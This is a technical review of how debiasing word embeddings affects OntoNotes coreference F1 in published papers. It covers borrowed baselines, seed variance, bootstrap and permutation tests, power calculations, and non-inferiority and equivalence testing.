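The baseline scores also match those of Lee and colleagues exactly, at 67.7 on the development documents and 67.2 on the test documents. Zhao and colleagues say they retrained the system in each condition, but a new training run would be unlikely to reproduce both scores to the tenth. They must have had a working copy of the original system, since they also scored it on WinoBias, and Lee and colleagues may have trained that copy. If so, the 1.3 points include any difference between the two groups' training runs. This would not affect comparisons among the other four rows.

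Lu and colleagues tested similar treatments on the 2017 system without using placeholders for names. Instead, they left a gendered word unchanged if it referred to the same person as a proper name. The test scores were 67.2 for the original, 67.1 with debiased vectors, 67.4 with swapped data and 67.1 with both. Combining the treatments lowered the score by only 0.1 points, which supports the view that placeholders caused most of the loss in the WinoBias paper. The 67.1 for debiased vectors alone provides the missing row and suggests that debiasing does little harm even when names stay in the text.

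### The same package on the test documents

On the test documents, Zhao and colleagues reported scores only for the original (67.2) and the full package (66.5). This loss of 0.7 points is half of what they found on the development documents. The older feature-based system lost 0.4 points.

The two estimates of the loss in score differ by 0.7 points, more than twice the loss that debiasing papers typically report. Part of the reason may be that Lee and colleagues designed their system using the development documents, which could give the original system an advantage there. The original's score fell by 0.5 from the development documents to the test documents, while the score with the full package rose by 0.2. Chance could also explain the difference. Because the test results don't separate the components, we can't tell how much of the 0.7 came from the placeholders.

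Zhao and colleagues describe the OntoNotes losses from everything except placeholders as "insignificant". They report no statistical test for OntoNotes, so the word can only mean that the losses looked small to them. The asterisks in their tables mark statistical significance only for the difference between pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical scores on WinoBias.

### Borrowed baselines

Training a coreference system takes time, so some papers copy the baseline from an earlier one. *A Causal Inference Method for Reducing Gender Bias in Word Embedding Relations*, by Yang and Feng, is a clear example. Their method, half-sibling regression, predicts each neutral word's vector from the vectors of gender-specific words and subtracts the prediction, on the theory that gender is the main thing the two groups of words share.

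Yang and Feng started from the same Wikipedia GloVe vectors as *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, so the text and vocabulary match. They trained the 2017 system on their own vectors and got 66.2, but took the scores for the GloVe baseline (66.5), Hard Debias and GN-GloVe from the earlier paper. The apparent loss of 0.3 therefore compares training runs by two different groups, and includes the effects of any differences in software, preprocessing or stopping point, as well as random variation between runs.

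Such differences can easily reach 0.3 points. When *Double-Hard Debias* retested the released GN-GloVe vectors without their gender coordinate, the system scored 66.4, which is 0.5 points higher than the 65.9 in the original paper, even though the vectors were the same and the system was nominally the same.

Yang and Feng also trained the system on one other set of debiased vectors, and it again scored 66.2. That comparison is cleaner, but it only shows that two debiasing methods did equally well. To measure how debiasing changed the score, they also needed to train the system on the original GloVe vectors.

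*Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?* took the same three scores from the same source, so three papers that seem to agree on a loss of 0.3 points all rely on a single baseline of 66.5. If that baseline were 0.3 too high, all three losses would disappear. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than it would be if each paper had its own baseline.

Dawkins notes that later papers kept the 2017 system and changed only the embeddings "for the sake of fair comparison". For the comparison to be fair, the same people must also run the baseline. Researchers could also use the wrong system by mistake, because the code page for WinoBias, by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), directs readers to the code for a later coreference system from 2018, not the one in the paper. Anyone who compared that system's result with 67.2 would be comparing two different systems.

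### How much a controlled comparison can change

Comparisons of coreference systems show how misleading uncontrolled differences can be. *A Controlled Reevaluation of Coreference Resolution Models* (Porada, Zou and Cheung, 2024) compared four systems that use a language model to encode the text and then score possible links. Newer systems had higher reported scores, but they also used newer language models and were often trained for longer. The oldest of the four, C2F, is a direct successor to the 2017 system.

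Porada and colleagues first rebuilt each of the four systems and checked that it came within 0.2 points of its published score. They then used the same language model, DeBERTa-large, in all four and tried the same range of training lengths and network sizes for each.

| System | Published test F1 | Development F1 with equal language model and tuning |
|---|---|---|
| C2F (2018) | 76.9 | 81.2 |
| S2E (2021) | 80.3 | 80.5 |
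| WLC (2021) | 81.0 | 81.1 |
| LingMess (2023) | 81.4 | 81.7 |

The two columns use different documents, so only the gaps within each column are comparable. When the conditions were equal, the gap between the oldest system and the best one shrank from 4.5 points to 0.5. S2E had seemed 3.4 points better than C2F, but was 0.7 points worse under those conditions.

With the same language model in all four systems but without the extra tuning, the gap between C2F and LingMess was 0.9 points. Equal tuning reduced it to 0.5. Tuning alone therefore changed the comparison by 0.4 points, which is more than the loss at issue in most debiasing papers. Static embeddings are a different case, and using default settings in both arms avoids much of this problem. But the results are a good reason not to trust a difference of 0.3 points between systems that different groups trained.

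### A checklist for reading a paper's set-up

- Do both sets of vectors come from the same text, and do they cover the same words, including words with capital letters?
- Did the researchers train the baseline themselves? If its score matches an earlier paper's to the tenth, look for a note saying where it came from.
- Did they retrain the system for each set of vectors, with the same settings, tuning and stopping rule, and keep the vectors fixed during training?
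- Did anything else change along with the vectors, such as the training data or the treatment of names? If so, look for two rows that differ only in the vectors, and subtract those.
- Did the researchers score both systems with the same scorer on the same version of the documents?
- If the paper calls a loss insignificant, is there a test of the OntoNotes difference, or only of the bias gap?

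## Published scores before and after debiasing

When researchers retrain a coreference system on debiased vectors, OntoNotes F1 usually falls by a few tenths of a point. In published comparisons that change only the vectors, the results range from a loss of 0.9 points to a gain of 0.4.

### The main scores

Three papers provide most of the evidence, because each scored both the original vectors and several debiased sets. In the table below, the 2018 column comes from *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, the 2020 column from *Double-Hard Debias*, and the 2021 columns from Dawkins. All three papers started from the same GloVe vectors, trained on English Wikipedia. The 2018 and 2020 papers used the 2017 coreference system. Dawkins used the stronger 2018 system by Lee and colleagues, which also takes ELMo vectors as input, and those were not debiased.

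| Vectors | 2018 | 2020 | 2021 | 2021, with swapped data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GloVe | 66.5 | 66.5 | 72.3 | 72.0 |
| Hard Debias | 66.2 | 66.2 | 72.2 | 71.8 |
| Hard Debias on every word | | 66.0 | | |
| GN-GloVe | 66.2 | 66.1 | | |
| GN-GloVe without its gender coordinate | 65.9 | 66.4 | 72.2 | 71.4 |
| Gender-preserving debiasing | | 66.1 | | |
| Gender-preserving debiasing of GN-GloVe | | 66.3 | | |
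| Double-Hard Debias | | 66.4 | | |
| RAN-Debias | | | 72.4 | 71.1 |
| INLP | | | 71.6 | 72.1 |

"Hard Debias on every word" includes gendered words such as "mother". Gender-preserving debiasing comes from *Gender-preserving Debiasing for Pre-trained Word Embeddings* (Kaneko and Bollegala, 2019). It trains one small network to produce a debiased version of each vector and another to reconstruct the original from it, so the debiased version has to keep most of the information. The method also works on vectors that another method, such as GN-GloVe, has already debiased.

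*Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?* introduces RAN-Debias (repulse, attract, neutralize). The method pushes a word away from neighbours that are close only because they share a gender association, while keeping the word near its original position. For example, "mother" drops from 27th to 144th among the nearest neighbours of "nurse", while "midwife" stays second.

The effect of debiasing is the difference between a score and the original vectors' score in the same column. Scores in different columns also differ for other reasons. Hard Debias scores 66.2 in 2020 and 72.2 in 2021, but the newer coreference system explains nearly all of that 6.0-point gain, since the original vectors' score also rises by 5.8 points.

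The papers round their scores to one decimal place, so a reported difference of 0.3 could be anything from 0.2 to 0.4, and a difference of 0.1 could be almost nothing. Each score also appears to come from a single training run, since none of the three papers gives an average or a range. The order of the methods also changes between columns, as dropping GN-GloVe's gender coordinate lowers the score by 0.3 in the 2018 column and raises it by 0.3 in the 2020 column.

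*Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings* and *Double-Hard Debias* both describe these results as "comparable performance". Dawkins calls the 2021 scores "largely consistent across all models" and concludes that neither debiased vectors nor swapped data "significantly degrades" the system. None of the three papers reports a statistical test of the OntoNotes differences.

Lee and colleagues wrote that all the word representations in the 2017 system "contribute significantly", although removing the Turian vectors lowered the score by only 0.8 points. The lowest score in the 2021 columns is 1.2 points below the original, a larger loss that was nevertheless described as insignificant. The scores are therefore a better guide than the words used to describe them.

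### Scores from other papers

The score of 66.5 for the original vectors appears in five papers but probably comes from two training runs. *A Causal Inference Method for Reducing Gender Bias in Word Embedding Relations*, *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?* and an appendix by Dawkins reuse the score from the 2018 paper. The baseline in *Double-Hard Debias* seems to be a new run, because its WinoBias scores differ from those in the 2018 paper even though its OntoNotes score is the same.

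RAN-Debias and half-sibling regression both scored 66.2 in the 2017 system. Both methods' papers also report 66.2 for gender-preserving debiasing, close to the 66.1 in the table.

Lu and colleagues found that applying Hard Debias before training lowered the scores of both their coreference systems by 0.1 to 0.5 points, with and without swapped data. They call the effect on the 2017 system "negligible in all cases".

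The main exception to this pattern is *Dictionary-based Debiasing of Pre-trained Word Embeddings*, also by Kaneko and Bollegala. They tested three sets of vectors, including one from fastText, another algorithm for training static embeddings. The debiased version scored higher in all three cases:

| Vectors | Original | Debiased | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 62.6 | 62.7 | +0.1 |
| GloVe | 62.5 | 62.9 | +0.4 |
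| fastText | 63.3 | 63.4 | +0.1 |

The scores are lower than in other papers because Kaneko and Bollegala used the AllenNLP version of the 2017 system. This doesn't affect the comparison between original and debiased vectors, since they tested both with that version.

This method may have raised scores because it adds information as well as removing it. It trains a network to produce vectors that preserve the information in the original ones but also agree with each word's definition in WordNet, an electronic dictionary. Kaneko and Bollegala suggest that the definitions explain why their vectors also did better on most tests of word similarity. GloVe improved on all six of those tests and had the largest gain on OntoNotes. The gains therefore don't show that removing gender associations is harmless, because the definitions could have made up for a loss of accuracy.

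The rises could also be due to chance. If the method made no difference, all three scores would still rise one time in eight, and two of the rises are only 0.1 points. Even so, the paper describes the debiased scores as higher, while other papers describe losses of 0.3 points as comparable performance.

### Separating the vectors from the swapped data

Dawkins trained the coreference system twice on each set of vectors, once on the ordinary OntoNotes documents and once on those documents plus gender-swapped copies. The lowest of the ten scores, 71.1, came from a system that used both RAN-Debias vectors and the swapped copies. The difference between that score and the original 72.3 therefore combines the effects of debiasing the vectors and adding the swapped data.

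The table below separates the effect of debiasing the vectors from the effect of using swapped data, with differences calculated here from the published scores. The middle columns compare each debiased set with the original vectors under the same training data. The last column compares the same vectors with and without swapped data.

| Vectors | Effect of debiasing, ordinary data | Effect of debiasing, swapped data added | Effect of adding swapped data |
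|---|---|---|---|
| Original GloVe | | | −0.3 |
| Hard Debias | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| GN-GloVe without its gender coordinate | −0.1 | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| RAN-Debias | +0.1 | −0.9 | −1.3 |
| INLP | −0.7 | +0.1 | +0.5 |

With ordinary data, three of the four methods barely change the score. INLP lowers it by 0.7 points, perhaps because it removes dozens of directions from the vectors. The loss may also be due to chance, since INLP scores slightly above the original vectors with swapped data. RAN-Debias has the best score of all with ordinary data and the worst with swapped data. Averaged over the two columns, the losses are 0.15 points for Hard Debias, 0.3 for INLP, 0.35 for GN-GloVe and 0.4 for RAN-Debias, so INLP no longer stands out.

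Swapped data lowered the score in four of five cases, by 0.46 points on average across all five. The differences vary widely, with a standard deviation of 0.67, so the average is uncertain. The usual formula for a 95% interval with five observations gives:

−0.46 ± 2.78 × 0.67 / √5 = −0.46 ± 0.83

The interval runs from about −1.3 to +0.4. This calculation, also made here rather than by Dawkins, relies on three assumptions:

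- The five differences are independent. This is reasonable, because no two of them share a training run.
- Swapping has the same underlying effect whichever vectors the system uses, and the differences vary only by chance. This is less certain, since swapping might matter more with some vectors than with others.
- The chance variation roughly follows a normal distribution, which five numbers are too few to check.

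The interval includes zero, so these results don't establish that swapped data lowers accuracy. They also don't rule out a loss of more than a point, so "largely consistent" is too optimistic. The estimate depends heavily on the INLP pair. There is no good reason to exclude that pair, but without it the average would be −0.7 and the interval would run from −1.4 to just above zero.

Other papers found smaller effects. Adding swapped data changed the score by −0.3 to +0.2 points in Zhao and colleagues' experiments with the 2017 system and in Lu and colleagues' experiments, excluding runs that debiased the vectors after training. These changes fall within the interval from Dawkins's scores. Lu and colleagues had expected some loss because they changed the training documents but not the test documents.

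The way Dawkins swapped the data could also have increased the loss. Zhao and colleagues and Lu and colleagues had special procedures for names, but Dawkins doesn't mention one. If there was none, a document about Mary would have a copy in which Mary is "he", and the system would learn less about which names go with which pronouns. Researchers could avoid any loss from this cause by using one of the other procedures.

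### Is the consistent direction evidence of a loss?

In the 2020 column, all seven debiased sets score below the original vectors. This looks like strong evidence that debiasing lowers accuracy. If debiasing made no difference, each debiased set would seem to have an even chance of scoring above or below the original, and the chance of all seven scoring below would be (1/2)<sup>7</sup>, or 1 in 128.

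That calculation, known as a sign test, assumes seven independent comparisons, but all seven share one baseline run. If the baseline scored well by luck, most or all of the debiased scores would fall below it for that reason alone. It is better to treat the column as eight training runs, one of which used the original vectors. If the vectors made no difference, each run would be equally likely to score highest, and the original would come first with a 1 in 8 chance. Its first place is therefore weak evidence that debiasing lowers accuracy.

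The seven debiased scores average 66.2, about 0.3 points below the original score. If they differ from one another only by chance, their spread gives a 95% interval for the loss of −0.1 (a slight gain) to 0.7 points. Most of the uncertainty comes from the single baseline run, so training the baseline several times would narrow the interval far more than testing more debiasing methods.

The other columns have their own baselines, so they do add evidence. The original vectors score highest of four sets in the 2018 column and second highest of five in each of the 2021 columns. Overall, a debiased set scores higher than the original in 2 of 18 comparisons.

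If the choice of vectors made no difference, the original vectors would be equally likely to rank anywhere in each column, which gives 4 × 8 × 5 × 5 = 800 equally likely combinations. In 15 of these, two or fewer debiased scores would beat their baselines, so the probability of a result at least this favourable to the original vectors is about 1 in 53.

This figure leaves out the other papers. The probability becomes about 1 in 22 if we add the three rises in *Dictionary-based Debiasing*, the two small rises Zhao and colleagues found when they changed only the vectors, and the four falls Lu and colleagues found. We calculated all these probabilities ourselves, after seeing the scores, and ignored ties. Together, the published results are moderate evidence that debiasing tends to cause a small loss, though no single paper shows one convincingly.

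The average loss is 0.4 points in the 2018 column, 0.3 in the 2020 column, and 0.2 and 0.4 in the 2021 columns. A reasonable estimate for a typical method is therefore about 0.3 points. This estimate may not hold for a particular method, because the averages include drastic treatments, such as INLP and Hard Debias on every word, and a milder method could lower scores less or not at all.

Some of the loss could also come from the coreference systems' default settings. These may give the original vectors slightly higher scores in every column, so including more comparisons can't correct for the effect.

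### How the loss compares with other choices

The typical loss from debiasing, 0.3 points, is smaller than the effect of many ordinary design choices in a coreference system. For example, the 2017 system scored 0.7 points lower with the Wikipedia vectors than with the GloVe vectors that Lee and colleagues used.

The Wikipedia set also covers fewer words, 322,636 compared with about 2.1 million for the GloVe set trained on a web crawl, so it probably lacks vectors for more of the words in OntoNotes. Missing capital letters may have lowered the score too. According to a footnote in *Double-Hard Debias*, the Wikipedia vectors were converted to lower case, but Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, who released them, state on their code page that they did not do this. Finally, different groups trained the two systems, so chance and small differences in set-up could account for part of the 0.7 points.

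*Dictionary-based Debiasing* allows a cleaner comparison because it reports scores for three sets of undebiased vectors in one system. The scores ranged from 62.5 with GloVe to 63.3 with fastText, a difference of 0.8 points. Debiasing changed the scores by at most 0.4 points. These vectors also differed in source text and vocabulary, but that is normal when choosing between ready-made embeddings.

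Changes to the system itself can affect the score even more. Lee and colleagues gained 1.6 points on the test documents by combining five copies of their system, trained from different random starting points. Moving from the 2017 system to the 2018 one with ELMo raised the score by 5.8 points with the same Wikipedia vectors. But the two best systems before Lee and colleagues' scored 65.3 and 65.7, so researchers have treated differences of about 0.4 points as progress.

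These comparisons show roughly how large the loss from debiasing is, but the loss still counts. Someone who switches to better vectors could debias those too, and would then have to compare the result with the higher score those vectors get without debiasing.

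## How much F1 changes by chance

OntoNotes F1 varies by chance in two ways. Training runs that use the same vectors produce slightly different systems, and a trained system would get a different score on another set of 348 test documents.

### Chance in the training run

The random seed determines the network's starting weights, the order of the training documents, and which parts of the network dropout switches off at each step. To measure the seed's effect, a researcher trains the same system several times, changing only the seed, and calculates the standard deviation of the F1 scores, which is roughly how far a typical run's score is from the average.

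Using the same seed for the original and debiased vectors doesn't remove chance differences in F1. The two systems receive different inputs, so their training diverges from the first step, and a seed that works well for one may not work well for the other. Even two runs with identical vectors and seeds can differ. According to *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), exact repeatability is often impractical on GPUs, and researchers should plan for the variation.

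### Chance in the test documents

Researchers estimate the second kind of chance without any further training, usually with a paired bootstrap:

1. Draw 348 documents at random from the test set, putting each one back after drawing it. Some documents will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Score both systems on this new set, and record the difference in F1.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences gives a 95% interval.

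The bootstrap is "paired" because both systems are scored on the same documents in each draw. If a draw contains many difficult telephone calls, both scores fall, but the difference between them changes much less.

A permutation test uses the same outputs to estimate how often chance alone would produce a difference in F1 at least as large as the observed one. The program swaps the two systems' answers on each document with probability one half, recalculates the difference, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of these shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the observed one. The test doesn't give a confidence interval, so it can't show how large a loss would still be consistent with the data.

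The official OntoNotes scorer adds up counts over all documents before calculating F1, so a long document has more influence than a short one. Averaging a separate F1 for each document gives a different number. Some of the 348 documents are parts of the same original text, and two parts of one broadcast are likely to share people and topics. Sampling whole texts instead of parts avoids treating these parts as independent.

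There seems to be no published interval of this kind for OntoNotes F1. Some coreference papers, including *LingMess* (2022), use permutation tests instead. *Challenges to Evaluating the Generalization of Coreference Resolution Models* (2023) ran 10,000 permutations on the 343 development documents and counted p-values below 0.1 as significant. The difference between systems scoring 81.7 and 81.2 was significant, but the difference between systems scoring 81.2 and 81.1 was not. For a difference of 0.5 to be significant, its standard error (the standard deviation due to the choice of documents) can't have been much more than 0.5 / 1.645 = 0.3. A 95% interval would then have extended at most about 0.6 points either side of the difference.

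*Quality over Quantity* (Biswas and Dyer, 2026) does report intervals, but for Bengali. It compares ways of training a coreference system, using a paired bootstrap on 71 test documents. One difference was −0.81 points, with a 95% interval from −1.41 to −0.25, and another was −0.46, with an interval from −0.97 to +0.04. These intervals extend 0.5 to 0.6 points either side of the estimate. Interval widths shrink with the square root of the number of documents, so 348 similar documents would give about ±0.25 points. This is only a rough guide to OntoNotes, because Biswas and Dyer averaged F1 over documents and gave their systems the locations of the mentions. But it suggests that the choice of documents alone could account for much of a 0.3-point loss.

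### Why testing one pair of systems isn't enough

A bootstrap or permutation test compares two trained systems, but doesn't measure how much their F1 would change if they were retrained with different random seeds. If the debiased system scores significantly lower, the same two systems would probably also differ in that direction on other documents of the same kind. The difference may still come from the seeds rather than from debiasing.

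Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, showed how often comparing single runs misleads. They compared a neural network with itself on seven tasks, such as finding the names of people and places in text. For each task, they trained 100,000 copies that differed only in their random numbers and treated the two halves as competing approaches. They compared single runs from each half using a bootstrap test. A sound method should find a significant difference in at most 5% of pairs, but the test found one in 10.7% to 34.5%, depending on the task.

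Picking the best of 50 runs on the development data before testing still left false alarms in 9.4% to 29.1% of pairs. Comparing the averages of 25 runs per side with Welch's t-test lowered the rate to between 4.6% and 5.2%. The test measures the difference between two averages against the variation among runs.

A newer experiment shows that a narrow bootstrap interval can be misleading. Yuan and Zobel (2025), in *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks*, trained each of their models with 100 seeds on up to three text classification tasks. When they bootstrapped the test results of the language model BERT on classifying financial news as positive, negative or neutral, the F1 was 96 with a standard deviation of only 0.6 points. Across the 100 seeds, however, the average F1 was 83 with a standard deviation of 11.1, and most runs scored far below 96.

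Across all of Yuan and Zobel's language models and tasks, the standard deviation between seeds ranged from 2 to 21 points. They used the same untuned training settings for every model, and some runs probably failed to learn the task. Coreference systems vary much less, so these figures can't be used to estimate the variation on OntoNotes.

The two kinds of chance also overlap. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes a way to check whether lucky seeds produce better networks, by splitting the test data in two and seeing whether the runs that do well on one half also do better than average on the other. The paper argues that differences between seeds, which could exceed one percentage point of accuracy, came almost entirely from the limited size of the test set. On this view, a lucky run makes different mistakes from other runs, and the test set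 happens to contain fewer of the examples it gets wrong. Repeated runs are still necessary because a single score includes that luck, but adding the two kinds of variation together could count some of the variation twice.

### How much OntoNotes F1 varies between runs

Concern about random seeds was already well known when most of the debiasing papers appeared. In *Reporting Score Distributions Makes a Difference*, Reimers and Gurevych (2017) reran two systems for recognising names that had published scores of 91.21 and 90.94. Over 86 seeds, the first system scored between 89.99 and 91.00, always below its published score. Its median was 90.64, while the second system's median was 90.81 over 41 seeds. The standard deviations were only 0.24 and 0.18 points, but that was enough variation for the published scores to rank the two systems in the wrong order.

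The best evidence for OntoNotes comes from *Revealing the Myth of Higher-Order Inference in Coreference Resolution* (Xu and Choi, 2020). Xu and Choi trained six coreference systems five times each and reported how much the scores varied, which they said they could not find in earlier papers. One system uses the language model BERT and another uses SpanBERT. The other four extend the SpanBERT system with a step that uses information about groups of mentions to improve its links.

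| System | Best run | Average of five runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 77.4 | 77.3 | 0.1 |
| SpanBERT | 79.9 | 79.7 | 0.1 |
| SpanBERT with attended antecedent | 79.7 | 79.4 | 0.2 |
| SpanBERT with entity equalization | 79.4 | 78.9 | 0.4 |
| SpanBERT with span clustering | 79.7 | 79.2 | 0.3 |
| SpanBERT with cluster merging | 80.2 | 79.9 | 0.2 |

The highest standard deviation, 0.4 for entity equalization, looks like a mistake. Each score is the average of three metrics, and an average can't vary more than its most variable part. Xu and Choi list standard deviations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2 for the three metrics. The metrics also average 79.1, not the reported 78.9. Combining the other five systems gives a typical standard deviation of about 0.2, or 0.24 if the doubtful figure is included.

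Five runs are too few to measure a standard deviation precisely. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a measured value of 0.2 is compatible with a true value from about 0.12 to 0.57. Combining several systems narrows this range, but only if they vary by a similar amount.

These systems are also more modern than the one most debiasing papers use. Chen, Fan and colleagues (2018) report a closer match in a footnote to *PreCo*, which introduced a large coreference dataset. They added ELMo vectors to the 2017 system and got 70.0 ± 0.3 on OntoNotes. They don't say how many runs this covers, or whether 0.3 is a standard deviation or another measure of spread.

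It also matters which run a paper reports, since the best run in the table was 0.1 to 0.5 points above the average. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the best of five runs would beat the average by about 0.35 points. Reporting the best of five debiased runs next to a single baseline run could therefore unintentionally hide a real loss of 0.3 points.

### The same vectors in two papers

Two debiasing papers happened to run the coreference check on GN-GloVe without its gender coordinate, so comparing their results gives some idea of how well the check repeats. *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings* reports an F1 of 65.9, the lowest of four sets, while *Double-Hard Debias* reports 66.4, tied for the highest of seven debiased sets.

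Both papers include three other sets of vectors, though the two groups may have applied Hard Debias slightly differently. The table shows how the results changed, including the bias gap on Type 1 WinoBias sentences.

| Vectors | Change in OntoNotes F1 | Type 1 gap, 2018 | Type 1 gap, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GloVe | 0.0 | 30.2 | 29.0 |
| Hard Debias | 0.0 | 15.7 | 19.7 |
| GN-GloVe | −0.1 | 20.5 | 12.0 |
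| GN-GloVe without its gender coordinate | +0.5 | 16.1 | 10.2 |

(For the original vectors, the 2020 scores imply a gap of 29.5 rather than the 29.0 printed in the paper.)

The four changes in F1 give another estimate of how much single runs vary. If the two groups' runs differed only by chance, the standard deviation of one run would be the square root of (0.0² + 0.0² + 0.1² + 0.5²) / 8, or about 0.18. This is close to Xu and Choi's figures, but an estimate from four pairs could easily be off by a factor of two.

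The bias gap was much less stable, with a standard deviation of about 4 points by the same calculation. Hard Debias had the smallest gap of the three debiased sets in the table in the 2018 paper and the largest in the 2020 paper. Part of this change may come from differences in how the two groups ran the test.

### How far apart two single runs can be

The available estimates suggest that a single run's F1 has a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3 points. Planning with 0.3 is safer, because estimates from a few runs are often too low.

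The variance of the difference between two independent runs is the sum of their variances. With a standard deviation of 0.3 points per run, the difference has a standard deviation of √(0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.42 points. If debiasing has no effect, about 95% of differences will fall within 1.96 standard deviations of zero, or 1.96 × 0.42 ≈ 0.8 points in either direction. With a standard deviation of 0.2 points per run, the range is still 0.55 points in either direction.

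All but one of the published comparisons that change only the vectors show an F1 difference within 0.8 points. The exception is a 0.9-point loss for RAN-Debias with gender-swapped training data. With around 20 such comparisons, about one should fall outside that range by chance.

### How many runs it takes to detect a loss

Statistical power is the probability that an experiment will detect a real effect, and researchers conventionally aim for at least 80%. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two dialogue systems, one of which 65% of all people prefer. A survey of 100 people would find a significant preference more than 80% of the time, but a survey of 25 would do so only about 30% of the time.

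In the coreference check, the number of training runs takes the place of the number of people. The usual formula for the runs needed with each set of vectors is:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of one run and δ is the true loss the researcher wants to detect. The 1.96 comes from using a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from requiring 80% power. For a loss of 0.3 points and a standard deviation of 0.3, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 × 0.09 / 0.09 = 15.7, so the researcher needs 16 runs with the original vectors and 16 with the debiased ones. The table gives the number of runs per set of vectors for other cases.

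| True loss | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| 0.3 | 7 | 16 | 28 |
| 0.1 | 63 | 142 | 252 |

Detecting a loss one third as large takes about nine times as many runs. Xu and Choi's simplest systems took about seven hours each to train on one GPU. At that speed, the 32 runs needed to detect a loss of 0.3 points would take 9 days, and the 284 runs needed for a loss of 0.1 would take 83 days. Many research groups could do the 32 runs, especially if they split them across several GPUs.

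The formula depends on several assumptions:

- The runs are independent, and scores vary equally with both sets of vectors.
- The scores roughly follow a normal distribution. If a few runs fail badly, the formula will be unreliable.
- The researcher knows σ. A t-test, which estimates it from the runs themselves, needs about one more run per set.
- The test documents and the system's settings stay the same. More runs reduce the chance variation from training, but they don't make the test set any larger.

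The last assumption also limits the result to the settings the researcher used, such as the 2017 system's defaults. Other settings might give a different result because, as *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) explains, changing only the seed covers a small and unrepresentative part of all the systems one could train with a given design.

A researcher can estimate σ from a small set of pilot runs. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* suggests about ten, using the same seeds for both systems and measuring the standard deviation of the paired differences. Pairing reduces the number of runs needed if sharing a seed makes the two scores rise and fall together.

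A pilot that is too small can lead a researcher to plan too few runs. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, found that standard deviations from five runs are about 6% too low on average and can easily be 40% too low. In the coreference check, a 40% error would reduce the estimated standard deviation from 0.3 to 0.18, and the researcher would plan 6 runs instead of 16. Colas and colleagues, who work on reinforcement learning, recommend at least 20 pilot runs and then more runs than the formula gives. They also recommend Welch's t-test, because bootstrapping a handful of runs gave false alarms about 10% of the time instead of 5%.

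Card and colleagues offer a more flexible method for cases where the formula's assumptions don't hold. The researcher writes a program that simulates scores with a chosen loss and realistic variation, applies the planned test, and repeats this thousands of times. The power is the share of runs that give a significant result in the right direction. Card and colleagues warn against calculating power from the difference an experiment has just found, since chance affects that difference too. The researcher should choose δ beforehand, as the smallest loss worth detecting.

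### What happens with too few runs

An experiment with low power will miss most real losses and overestimate those it detects. Suppose debiasing lowers F1 by 0.3 points, the standard deviation of F1 is also 0.3, and a researcher trains one system with each set of vectors. The difference must exceed 0.83 points to be significant, so the researcher has only an 11% chance of detecting the loss. In about 24% of cases, the debiased system will score higher than the original.

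A statistically significant difference must be at least 2.8 times the true loss, and will average about 1.0 point. About one in 30 significant results will show a gain instead of a loss. Card and colleagues call the exaggeration a Type-M (magnitude) error and the wrong direction a Type-S (sign) error. With five runs per set, a test would still detect the loss only about 30% of the time.

Low statistical power works in favour of researchers who hope to show that debiasing doesn't lower accuracy, whereas in most research it makes the hoped-for effect harder to find. The fewer runs they do, the less likely they are to detect a loss. A report of no significant loss therefore means little unless the paper also gives the smallest loss it could have detected. With one run per set of vectors, the smallest loss an experiment can detect with 80% power is about 1.2 points, four times the typical loss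 in published comparisons.

Combining papers reduces the uncertainty from chance because each paper adds runs. The three main papers report four sets of comparisons with separate baselines, and the average loss across them is 0.32 points. If a single run has a standard deviation of 0.3 and all the methods have the same true effect, the 95% interval for that loss is about zero to 0.65 points. With a standard deviation of 0.2, it is about 0.1 to 0.54 points. Neither interval includes the chance variation from the choice of test documents, which are the same in all four comparisons.

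## Testing whether a loss is small enough to accept

To show that a loss in F1 is small enough to accept, a researcher has to choose a margin of acceptable loss before seeing the scores, then show that the confidence interval for the loss lies within it. A non-significant difference isn't enough, because there may have been too few training runs to detect a loss.

Researchers in other fields make the same mistake. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* describes a review by Greene and colleagues of 88 medical reports that investigated or claimed equivalence between treatments. Of these, 59 claimed equivalence because a test for a difference gave a non-significant result. Only 23% used a suitable test with a margin chosen beforehand. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, checked 16 claims that a language model compressed to save memory performs as well as the original. "Comparable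 performance" in a debiasing paper is the same kind of claim. None of the 16 stated a margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and the other six cited a result the researchers had already measured.

### Non-inferiority and equivalence

The tests come from drug trials, where a new treatment may be cheaper or safer than the standard one and only has to work about as well. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) defines both kinds of claim by where the confidence interval lies.

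Non-inferiority means that the new treatment is not worse than the standard by more than the margin. In the coreference check, the loss is the average F1 with the original vectors minus the average F1 with the debiased ones. With a margin of 0.5 points, the debiased vectors are non-inferior if the upper limit of the interval for the loss is below 0.5. The lower limit doesn't affect the result, even if it shows a large gain.

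Equivalence means that the difference is smaller than the margin in both directions, so the whole interval has to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains the usual procedure, called two one-sided tests. One test is for a loss of 0.5 or more, the other is for a gain of 0.5 or more, and equivalence requires rejecting both. If each test has a 5% error rate, this is the same as checking that the 90% interval lies inside the margin. The European Medicines Agency is stricter and asks for a 95% interval, which allows each test an error rate of only 2.5%.

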